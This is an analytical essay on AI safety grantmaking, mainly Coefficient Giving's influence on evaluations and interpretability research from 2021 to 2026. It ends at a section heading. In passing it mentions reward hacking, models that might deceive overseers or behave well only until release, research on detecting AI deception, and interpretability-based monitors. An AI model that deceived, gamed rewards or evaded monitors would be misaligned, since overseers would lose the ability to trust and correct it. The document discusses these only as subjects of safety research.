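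Manifund counted 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI teams, or about $23 million per person in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser told potential applicants that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress how much influence they would have.

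A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Dividing Manifund's totals by this estimate gives $9 million to $19 million per person in 2025 and $31 million to $62 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's 43 people would make up most or all of the worldwide total, so the two counts probably differ on who qualifies as a grantmaker. Still, all of these estimates for 2026 put the average per person in the tens of millions of dollars.

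SFF spreads its grant decisions more widely. Twelve part-time recommenders handled the $63 million in its main 2026 round, or about $5 million each. Another 40 or so people can approve quick grants from personal budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. Money that moves from Coefficient Giving to SFF therefore goes to a funder where each person controls much less, even when Moskovitz is the donor in both cases.

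### Adding companies and governments

All these shares exclude money that philanthropists don't control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025. Even if it had spent all $10 million in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year would have fallen by only about one percentage point, to 71%.

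More outside money arrived in 2026. Manifund lists a $5 million fund from the AI training company Mercor and a promise from the chipmaker Nvidia to give British researchers computing time over five years, which Nvidia values at $250 million. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include AI companies as well as AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, so part of its money is already counted in the table. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million through a programme called AI Forge.

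Counting a fifth of Nvidia's promise, all of Mercor's fund and all of the Alignment Project adds roughly $90 million to the 2026 total, which lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 51%.

The pay and computing costs of safety researchers inside AI companies probably matter much more, but no comparable public total exists for them. Coefficient Giving noted that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. If companies employed 500 safety researchers at a yearly cost of $2 million each, including computing, they would spend $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The table shows how Coefficient Giving's share changes with the amount of company and government spending added to Manifund's totals.

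| Added company and government spending | Coefficient Giving's share, 2025 | Coefficient Giving's share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 54% |
| $100 million | 61% | 51% |
| $500 million | 38% | 43% |
| $1 billion | 26% | 35% |
| $2 billion | 16% | 26% |

Whether Coefficient Giving's share of spending rises or falls from 2025 to 2026 can depend on which funders are counted. Among philanthropists, its share falls. If companies and governments spent $500 million or more in both years, its share of all spending would rise, because its own budget more than doubled. Company spending has probably grown too, so its actual share of all spending could have risen or fallen.

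A nonprofit that tests AI companies' models may not want those companies to pay its salaries, so the first row of the table is the most relevant to it. The rows further down are more useful to someone who wants to know how much of the world's safety research Coefficient Giving pays for.

### Missing from the records

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* publicly lists each grant's recipient, focus area, amount and date. One entry records $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of the research group Timaeus. Readers can sort the entries by topic and see where the money went, but they can't see which officer found a grant, argued for it or had doubts about it.

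Coefficient Giving sometimes names its staff elsewhere. Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If every entry listed the staff who recommended the grant, researchers could compare what a team funded before and after an officer left.

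Grant records also omit rejected proposals, so they don't show whether a funder that makes few grants for theoretical research dislikes theory or receives few good proposals. Some smaller funders publish at least the number of applications. One $1 million grant round on Manifund's platform in 2026 drew 581 applications and funded 33. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received no funding from the round. Coefficient Giving said in its job notice that its technical team had so few grantmakers that it had to triage promising proposals aggressively, but it gave no numbers.

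A list of final grants can also leave out decisions that somebody reversed. In September 2026, the head of the organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds acknowledged that some applications recommended by SFF's evaluators had failed to go through.

Finally, grant records don't show what other donors would have done. Todd estimated that organisations in the fields Good Ventures had left faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round, which suggests that other donors had not filled the gap. This was one recommender's estimate, and it covers only the fields Good Ventures left. If Coefficient Giving had refused the renewal, other donors might have replaced much of Epoch AI's $68 million, or Epoch AI might have had to shrink, and the database entry doesn't show which.

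## What grantmakers say about their own influence

Grantmakers can supply history that a grant database leaves out, such as whether the founders of a start-up that received $1 million first asked for $10,000. Several have written about their own influence since late 2025, mostly in posts meant to recruit more grantmakers. Mendel's account is the most detailed.

### More grants, and more good ones

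Mendel argued that grant officers affect which proposals exist as well as which are funded. He was responding to a common view that a new officer can only change decisions about borderline proposals, where little is at stake, because any competent officer would recognise the excellent ones. As evidence, he reported in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that his team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same while its headcount and grants roughly tripled.

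That would be surprising if the team had already been finding most of the good projects. Suppose it made 60 grants in the first year, six of them excellent, and an extra 120 the next year. If few excellent projects were left to find, the extra 120 would be mostly mediocre. On Mendel's account, about 12 of them would be excellent, and the team could have funded those earlier if it had had the people to find or develop them.

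But the team was judging its own grants, and many of the new projects had had little time to produce results. Mendel did not rate individual grants in his post. His statement is better evidence of what the staff expected from the grants than of what the grants achieved.

Mendel also called the team's strategy underdeveloped. If the team neglects a subject, he thought, there is a good chance that nobody has had the time or expertise to look into it. He wrote that even junior staff could help shape the strategy, and his own start in the job is consistent with that. He joined in late 2024, and in early February 2025 he and two colleagues announced the technical RFP, which offered $40 million, according to the list of posts under his forum username, jake_mendel. According to MATS, trainees can help plan new organisations and draft part of a future RFP, with about as much freedom as a new grantmaker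 has.

### From a $10,000 request to a start-up

Mendel's main example is a grant for formal software verification, in which programmers state exactly what the software must do and then prove mathematically that the code does it, often with a program that checks each step of the proof. Programmers usually test software by running it on examples instead.

In late 2024, the researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing for an experiment. Mendel spoke to him a few times and encouraged him to make bigger plans. Rajashree Agrawal joined the conversations, which ended with a $1 million grant for the pair to try to found something ambitious in formal verification. Mendel liked the field because it could help defenders more than attackers, and because it might reduce reward hacking, where an AI model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A proof should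 be harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a model can write code that passes every test and still doesn't do its job.

Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem. According to Mendel, it was the first formal verification company that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted, and it then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. In January 2026 the four-person company announced $6 million from investors led by Khosla Ventures, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

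Mendel, who made the grant, reports that the founders, Gross and Agrawal, say they would have been very unlikely to set such big goals without it. This secondhand account is narrower than the story as a whole, because it concerns the founders' ambitions and leaves open whether they would have started a smaller verification project anyway.

Gross was interested in the subject before he met with Mendel about it. He had worked on verified cryptography at MIT, and his PhD thesis dealt with proof-checking software that becomes far too slow on large programs. In episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, he presented the start-up as a way to solve such problems now that AI models could write many of the proofs. He and Agrawal hadn't yet decided whether it would be a business or a nonprofit. He didn't mention the grant when he described these plans, but the interviewer hadn't asked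 about money.

Mendel goes further than the founders and infers that none of this would have happened without him. That is true only if no other officer would have encouraged the pair in the same way and no other funder or investor would have backed a plan of that size. The first condition is quite plausible, because a busy officer who receives a request for $10,000 has good reason to approve or reject it and move on to something larger.

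The second part is more doubtful, because investors have since put far more money into formal verification. John Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reported on a company founded early that year whose first funding round was 70 times the size of Mendel's grant. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*, reported that the London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million a month later, partly from Tallinn's investment firm. Neither deal proves that Gross and Agrawal could have found a backer in late 2024, and Theorem's progress may have encouraged later investors. But the field would probably have grown without the grant, which may mainly have given one capable team a head start.

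Theorem's valuation is also a poor measure of what the grant did for AI safety, since investors were estimating profits. The work with Anthropic is more relevant because it made widely available software harder to attack. But a proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down, as Kim points out, and those may omit something important.

### An officer's effect on a subfield

Mendel's colleague said that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less impactful grants in interpretability and theory. This is the most direct public claim about one officer's effect on a subfield. The colleague worked on the same team's grants, but admitted to knowing less than Mendel.

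The colleague gave three reasons. Mendel brought in better proposals because he improved the interpretability and theory parts of the RFP, advised applicants and thought up projects himself. He also assessed proposals in these subjects faster and was more comfortable defending them, so the team made more grants across more varied topics. Finally, he was better at choosing among proposals.

Only the last of these is taste in the narrow sense of picking the best proposals, and the colleague treated it as the obvious one. Much of Mendel's influence came earlier, when he helped decide which proposals would be considered.

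The second reason matters for accountability because senior staff mostly know a proposal through the officer's write-up. An officer who can't answer their questions about interpretability may leave a good interpretability grant unproposed. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker said similarly in March 2026 that a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months on a subject may not look that way to a chief executive with many other duties, so the officer has to explain why it is good. Internal scrutiny can therefore favour subjects that someone on staff can argue for well, even if nobody intends it to.

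Mendel made less of a difference than an expert would make to a team that had none. Max Nadeau, who joined the team in October 2023, had already researched the interpretability of image classifiers and language models, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Max Nadeau*.

A critic of Coefficient Giving, commenting under the same post, agreed with the colleague about how staff expertise affects grants. After three calls with the organisation, the critic concluded that it was able to fund work on what the critic considers the hard parts of alignment, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood them well enough. The critic guessed that one grantmaker who did could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. Because the two disagree about how good the current grants are, their agreement about the effect of expertise is stronger evidence than either comment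 alone.

If they are right, the mix of research that gets funded depends partly on who happens to accept a grantmaking job. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other subjects with as much potential as interpretability and theory, and that each would need a new grantmaker to lead it. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a set of notes for newcomers, warns that many people work much harder to find the best opportunities within a category than to compare categories. A specialist is well placed to find the best grants within a subject, but someone else may have to compare the next interpretability grant with the next grant in a subject that has no specialist.

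### No replacement grantmaker

Mendel argued that if a successful candidate had not been hired, the post would usually have stayed empty, and that this was true in his own case. He said this is because the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. People who know the field well tend to be settled in their jobs, and some strong researchers who do apply lack other skills that grantmaking requires.

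Muehlhauser described the same problem on the governance side in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

"No replacement" here means that nobody else met Coefficient Giving's own standard. It could have lowered that standard and replaced a missing officer with someone weaker, who would have made at least some of the same grants. Mendel said the team would lower its bar slightly, but he feared that lowering it a lot would do lasting harm, and he admitted that the team might have the balance wrong. The necessary experience may also be less rare than Mendel's account suggests. Muehlhauser wrote that several people hired straight from university or around graduate school had moved a great deal of money in their first 18 months,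 and that a shortage of managers limited how many his team could take on.

Mendel and Muehlhauser also differ in how they describe the effect of leaving a grantmaking post empty. Mendel wrote that when the post is filled, the money goes to projects that otherwise wouldn't have been funded. Muehlhauser wrote that when it is empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Both can be true, since a project may fail for lack of money and the funder may later spend that money on something else. But because the money would usually be spent later anyway, an officer who moves $30 million shouldn't get credit for the full amount. Her contribution is the difference between what the money does now and what it would have done a year later. That difference could be large if AI is advancing as fast as Muehlhauser expects, and smaller if most of the projects could wait.

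### Whether staff time is really the limit

The former grantmaker regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or delayed too long, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Applicants may therefore mistake a rejection for a judgment on their research. The former grantmaker also recalled that spending even a week or so on a subject the team had never properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities.

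Muehlhauser wanted new staff partly for active grantmaking. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and better tools for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. A grantmaker has more influence when she recruits a founder for such a project than when she reviews an application, because she picks both the problem and the person. Recruiting also takes far more staff time per dollar granted, so the shortage of grantmakers is partly a result of how Coefficient Giving has chosen to work.

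A commenter who had been an SFF recommender challenged him on this. SFF's temporary recommenders spend a month or two on applications and direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to use SFF's quick method if it works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

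Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient Giving. Others could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar. Some have found new uses for money since their last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. The rest are waiting in the queue. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders.

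More grantmakers would clear the queue and allow more frequent reviews, but they wouldn't by themselves change the funding bar or an organisation's wish for other donors. So Muehlhauser's answer is evidence that staff time is short, but less so than the title of his post implies.

Another commenter estimated that about 1,400 researchers and other staff worked full-time on AI safety and 50 people on grants for the field, or 28 per grantmaker, and asked why that wasn't enough grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that it was better to compare grantmakers with everyone who could work in the field if funded. On that view, the number of grantmakers needed depends on how fast the field should grow, which funders themselves judge.

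### How to test the claims

These writers have seen proposals, refusals and private conversations that outsiders haven't, and there is little reason to doubt the basic events they describe. Their estimates of their own importance deserve more caution. Mendel and Muehlhauser were recruiting, and the colleague also urged people to join. The former grantmaker had left Coefficient Giving but was about to join another funder. The same writer acknowledged that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe.

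They also had little to say about failure. Mendel told the story of Theorem but gave no example of a researcher who took his advice to think bigger and then wasted $1 million. He and the former grantmaker did admit possible mistakes, but these concerned hiring standards and slow hiring, which are failures to do more of the same. It was a commenter under Muehlhauser's post who brought up Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and called for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

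Coefficient Giving could test much of this with its own records, starting with a list of every applicant an officer encouraged to plan something larger, with the original request, the final grant and what came of it. If 30 people got similar encouragement and only one founded a company like Theorem, the usual effect of such conversations is much smaller than Mendel's example suggests. A hits-based funder might be satisfied with one in 30, but it would need to know the number.

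Researchers could test the colleague's claim by tracking interpretability and theory grants before Mendel arrived, during his time on the team and after he leaves. A rise after late 2024 would prove little on its own, because the RFP came out a few months later and the budget tripled. Researchers would also need to track subjects that the same RFP covered but that gained no specialist. Mendel's presence would be a likelier cause if interpretability and theory grew faster than those subjects while he was there and fell back relative to them after he left.

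Even then, Coefficient Giving might have hired an interpretability specialist because it already planned to spend more on interpretability. Declined job offers could help separate the specialist's influence from that plan. The organisation could compare subjects where its preferred specialist accepted with subjects where that person declined and the post stayed empty, since it had wanted to expand in both. With three or four hires in a round, gathering enough cases to detect a modest effect would take years. But Mendel and his colleague describe large effects, and even a handful of declined offers might be enough to cast doubt on them.

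## How funding shaped evaluations and interpretability research, 2021 to 2025

Outsiders can't see which job offers Coefficient Giving's preferred candidates declined, but they can see the dates of its public funding calls and grants. If a subfield was already growing quickly before the first grant, the funder didn't start it, though it may have sped it up or changed its direction. The five calls most relevant to evaluations and interpretability all came out under the funder's old name, Open Philanthropy.

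| Call | Launched | Size of each grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of deep learning systems | October 2021 | Up to $1 million | $16.6 million awarded |
| Benchmarks for AI agents | November 2023 | $300,000 to $3 million | $25 million awarded |
| Real-world impacts of language models | November 2023 | No range given | $2 million awarded |
| Capability evaluations | Early 2025 | $200,000 to $5 million | No total given |
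| Technical AI safety | February 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | $40 million planned |

### The 2021 call

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the first of these. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), they invited research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. They worried about systems built from large neural networks, which learn from examples and feedback. People might be unable to judge such a system's more complex work, and the system might learn to deceive them or to behave well only until its release. Beckstead and Bergal explained these worries because they thought researchers who understood them would do more useful work. They added that the views were their own and might not represent the whole organisation.

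Other people helped define the four research directions. Bergal's index of the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), credits the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on measuring and forecasting risks, Owain Evans on truthful AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, on better human feedback. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the part on interpretability.

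The awards followed in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total at $16.6 million, while Open Philanthropy's page of the same title originally listed $14.5 million. Of the 24 recipients listed, nearly all academics, eight worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, while one fell outside these groups. Good Ventures doesn't break the money down by research direction or describe the results. The grantees had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months, which is more than Coefficient Giving asks of most grantees today.

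### Benchmarks for AI agents

Measuring risks was a small part of the 2021 awards, at least by number of recipients. Two years later it became the technical team's main subject. Cotra largely drafted the November 2023 call for benchmarks, with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz. According to 80,000 Hours, she led the team's grantmaking in 2024.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out tasks with many steps instead of only answering questions. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others thought the excitement was overblown. Most existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement because they tested short answers, games or simple web searches. Cotra and her colleagues wanted benchmarks on which a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure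 people who feared an imminent catastrophe.

They described the benchmarks they wanted in unusual detail. Open Philanthropy gave priority to three properties:

- Construct validity: a good score should reflect a real ability, so staff preferred tasks from actual professions and set a higher bar for games.
- Consequential tasks: the hardest tasks should take a human expert at least a few hours and should matter a great deal if an agent could do them.
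- A continuous scale: scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for example because graders give partial credit.

Staff were willing to fund a benchmark even if it had only ten or twenty tasks, needed human graders, or cost thousands of dollars to run on a single task. They ruled out work on models' values, on whether models refuse harmful requests, and on better designs for agents. To get this money, researchers had to accept the staff's choice of topic and their view of what makes a good test.

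The researcher Lawrence Chan noted in *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting* (2023) that the call on real-world impacts, launched at the same time, was far less detailed than the one on benchmarks. It mostly listed possible projects, from randomised trials of AI tools at work to opinion polls. It closed in May 2024 after Coefficient Giving had funded $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million for benchmarks by that July. The more detailed call may have drawn better proposals, or staff may have cared more about benchmarks and put more time into them.

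Other organisations soon used some of the benchmarks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025), the British and American government AI safety institutes used two of them, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Berger reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also using some of them. This is better evidence that the benchmarks are useful than citations would be, because the testers could have picked others, but it doesn't show whether a bad score would have stopped a release.

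### A survey before the launch

Cotra expected the new benchmarks to bring superhuman AI sooner, because good measurements might show investors what agents could do and help developers improve them. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm, since people would take fast progress seriously if they could see it, and companies could tie their precautions to measured abilities. But she knew she might be the most optimistic of many people who could have launched such a funding call, which is the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises.

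Cotra (2023) reported in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* that she first consulted 47 senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 would still be a narrow majority of the 47. Support was less enthusiastic than the totals suggest, because 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

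The dissenters raised points that came up again later. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call would do more good than harm. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they revealed a dangerous ability. Oliver Habryka leaned in favor of the call, but not if the grants paid for something like a $5 million training run for more capable agents.

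By consulting 47 people, Cotra accepted more outside scrutiny than the normal approval process requires, but she chose them herself. She tried to cover universities, companies, policy groups and sceptical schools of thought, but the 17 respondents who agreed to be named include two Open Philanthropy colleagues, Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, and her husband, Paul Christiano. Christiano ran the organisation that housed ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent nonprofit METR. Cotra disclosed the marriage and made ARC Evals ineligible for the call, which dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest but also excluded one of the most experienced teams in the field.

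### Did the grants pay for better agents?

The worry about speeding up AI returned when the grants became public. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to two of them because the professors were building agents as well as testing them. One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. The other gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452, which Open Philanthropy said was for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, a company behind an open-source coding agent then called OpenDevin, and the critic suspected that the grant was directly funding it.

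Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection that funding benchmarks for AI agents could lead to better agents. Applicants couldn't propose a project whose main aim was to improve an agent, but they had to test at least one agent on their benchmark, and staff accepted that some teams would improve agents in the process. Nadeau told applicants in a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

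One commenter defended the grants in principle, arguing that it can be good to pay someone for useful work even if they also do harmful work, especially when the funder can easily check the result, as with a benchmark. The commenter also thought that "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, since some of that work is very good for the world and some very bad. But they were mildly sceptical that these particular grants would turn out well, because most projects of this kind are underwhelming.

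The evidence that the grants directly subsidized agent development is weak. Open Philanthropy describes the Carnegie Mellon grant as funding for a benchmark and doesn't mention OpenDevin, and the two university teams received about $1.6 million, which was little compared with what AI companies were spending on agents. However, the description gives no budget, so some of the money could have paid for work on the agent used in the tests.

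A successful benchmark could speed up AI more than any such spillover, because it gives every developer a target. The commenter replied that developers would otherwise have aimed at another benchmark of about the same quality. But the case for funding these benchmarks was that they would be much better than existing ones. If they reveal more about what agents can do, they probably also show developers more about what to fix. Cotra had accepted this downside from the start, and the survey respondents mostly agreed with her that the benchmarks were worth it.

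### The 68% count

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written in October 2024 by someone outside the team, found $28 million of technical grants so far that year. Of this, 68%, or about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarking. The remaining $9 million covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and everything else. Excluding evaluations, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the author projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% less than in 2022.

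The author spent a few hours downloading Open Philanthropy's grant list, selecting the entries on risks from advanced AI, removing the policy grants and sorting the rest by subject, usually by title alone. The author acknowledged that there were definitely errors. Sorting by title also hides some interpretability research, because a grant to a training programme counts as fieldbuilding even if half of the trainees later study interpretability.

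The projection scaled up ten months of published grants to a full year, so it missed any that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet listed. The organisation's later figures for 2024 technical grants totalled $40 million to $50 million, and Berger put spending on agent benchmarks at roughly $25 million. On those numbers, benchmarks took 50% to 63% of the budget and other technical work received $15 million to $25 million, which would still be 60% to 76% less than in 2022. The comparison is rough because the team and the author may define technical research differently, but the main finding still holds.

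The fall is partly an effect of timing, since a subfield can lose money when a call ends, without any officer deciding that it deserves less. Open Philanthropy dated the $14.5 million from the 2021 call to April 2022, and it had said it would not renew those grants, though it might invite outstanding grantees to apply for larger ones. If the author counted that entry outside evaluations, as its title suggests, it accounts for more than a quarter of the projected decline.

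The author objected mainly to the priority given to evaluations, which would show how and when dangerous AI systems emerged but wouldn't stop companies from building them or make anyone act on the results. Soares had told Cotra much the same a year earlier. Cotra answered that governments and companies need measurements before they can agree on precautions. This is plausible, but it means the value of $25 million in benchmarks depends on whether other people respond to the scores.

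### Whether evaluations needed the money

Work on evaluations was already growing when Cotra wrote her call for proposals. ARC Evals had started in 2022 and had tested GPT-4 and Claude before release. Academic teams had published several agent benchmarks, which Open Philanthropy gave applicants as examples. Cotra took her standard for a consequential task partly from Anthropic's safety policy, which proposed tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at about the same time as the call, so government testers would soon need evaluations to use.

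Governments and companies also paid for evaluations. The UK institute ran its own call for tests of extreme risks and built Inspect, free software for running evaluations. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund chose from more than 100 proposals in one round. The Frontier Model Forum lists grants from that round for testing AI agents in cybersecurity and for checking whether they can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

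These institutions also influenced the funder. In its 2025 call on capability evaluations, Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to use Inspect and copied several of the call's open research questions from a list by the UK institute. The officers who wrote the call were partly using philanthropic money to support a government's research priorities.

The 2025 call was needed because the earlier benchmarks were quickly becoming outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score had risen from under 2% to 25% soon after its release. Staff asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days, and for research on how to interpret the scores and how to give outside testers secure access to models. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* (2025) set a deadline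 of 1 April. A week before it, a staff member wrote that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived but that the other two subjects still had plenty of easy opportunities. The staff member also suggested some projects, describing them as personal ideas that colleagues might not endorse.

By then, researchers evidently needed little persuasion to build benchmarks. A grant officer probably had more influence over the two subjects that few applicants had chosen.

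Open Philanthropy very likely sped up evaluations research, though it didn't start it. Public benchmarks of agents' dangerous abilities are the clearest example, because the funding call was large, its requirements were specific, and two of the benchmarks it paid for were in official use by early 2025. Without Cotra, another officer might well have funded evaluations, since governments and companies wanted them so much, but would have been less likely to spend half or more of a year's technical budget on them.

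### Interpretability before and after the grants

Interpretability research was also growing before this funding arrived. In March 2020 Olah and his colleagues began a series of articles on circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable step. In one image classifier, for example, a neuron that detects wheels helps to activate one that detects cars, but only when the wheels are at the bottom of the picture. One keyword count of preprints on interpretability and related methods rose from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, before Open Philanthropy had made any awards from its call, and reached 657 in 2025.

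In *Interpretability*, his part of the 2021 call, Olah (2021) asked researchers to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. An auditor could then look for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Olah preferred a rigorous explanation of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole, as long as the method could in principle lead to a complete understanding. The largest circuit that anyone had explained had about 50,000 parameters, the numbers that a network learns, while language models had many orders of magnitude more.

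One obstacle was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron for "female" makes a neuron for "nurse" more active and one for "doctor" less active, an auditor has found a bias. But the connection is hard to interpret if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger version in which each unit stood for one thing.

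His own company, Anthropic, produced one of the best-known answers. In October 2023 its interpretability team used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate such mixtures, to extract thousands of cleaner features from a small language model. By 2025 Coefficient Giving considered sparse autoencoders the most widely studied approach and wanted applicants to look beyond them. A company-funded team had set the direction, and philanthropic grantmakers were responding to it.

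Olah had also won people over before the call for proposals existed. Christiano wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that he was much more optimistic about this kind of interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit for championing it. Beckstead and Bergal contributed mainly by choosing Olah to write the call. That was a people-based decision in Karnofsky's sense, except that they trusted him to describe a research agenda rather than to approve the grants.

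The awards moved interpretability research further into universities. The six interpretability recipients worked at Northeastern, Concordia, Princeton, Stanford, Toronto and the Technion in Israel. If the 24 recipients shared the money equally, interpretability received about $4 million. At least some of these researchers were already working on Olah's questions. In February 2022, two months before the awards, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov published a paper with two colleagues on where a language model stores facts, a question on Olah's list. A grant to such a team may pay for more students and computing without changing what it studies.

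Funding next went to nonprofits and training programmes. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $10.7 million in 2022, and Redwood invited people to Berkeley that autumn for an interpretability research programme. Open Philanthropy later gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, write free course materials and run a mentorship scheme. Its grant list for 2025 includes $660,000 for research expenses at MATS, a training programme that covers interpretability among other subjects, and the grant to Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training.

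Students needed little encouragement to take up interpretability. Olah recommended finding new circuits as a starter project because it reliably gave interesting results, and free software was available for reproducing the published examples. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS takes around 100 people a year and admits 4–7% of applicants, which implies at least 1,400 applications. Not all applicants want to study interpretability, but with so many more of them than places, money mainly determines how many can enter.

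Philanthropic funding came after the early growth of interpretability and probably helped it spread. Olah, his teams at two companies and the appeal of the first results had more to do with the field's start than grants did. Grants to universities and training programs plausibly increased the number of people working outside companies, which matters if company researchers change course.

### A specialist officer and a new emphasis

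Nadeau arrived just before the benchmark call and helped write it, although his background was in interpretability. Evaluations took most of the technical budget the following year. Cotra was leading the team, and her priorities seem to have counted for more than his background in deciding what the organisation funded.

The areas open for funding changed after Mendel joined in late 2024 and Cotra's benchmark call had closed. Seven of the 21 areas in the February 2025 technical call were about model transparency. This fits the claim by Mendel's colleague about his effect on interpretability grants, but there are no public totals for interpretability funding before and after he arrived. The list of areas shows what staff were willing to consider, but not how much they spent.

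The 2025 text also describes a different kind of interpretability from Olah's, who had wanted methods that could one day explain a whole network. Of the seven areas, Coefficient Giving starred only practical applications, such as steering a model's behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Staff had noticed that interpretability methods rarely beat simpler methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. They asked for benchmarks to compare interpretability techniques and were open to "useful kludges" that work without anyone fully understanding the model.

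Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change 22 months after the call. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that could pay off within 18 months. According to the update, fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic is building monitors on these translation tools and already uses some regularly, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

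The funder and the company may well have reached similar views separately. The reasons Lindsey gave were about which methods had worked, and doubts about the practical uses of interpretability were already public in 2025. Anthropic can act on its views more directly, because it can tell its interpretability researchers what to work on next, whereas an officer at the funder has to write a call for proposals and hope that good researchers apply.

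Other donors may soon weaken any single grantmaker's influence over interpretability research. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deception by AI models. A researcher whose idea doesn't interest Mendel or Nadeau can now apply there instead, if the idea concerns deception.

### The complaint about neglected theory

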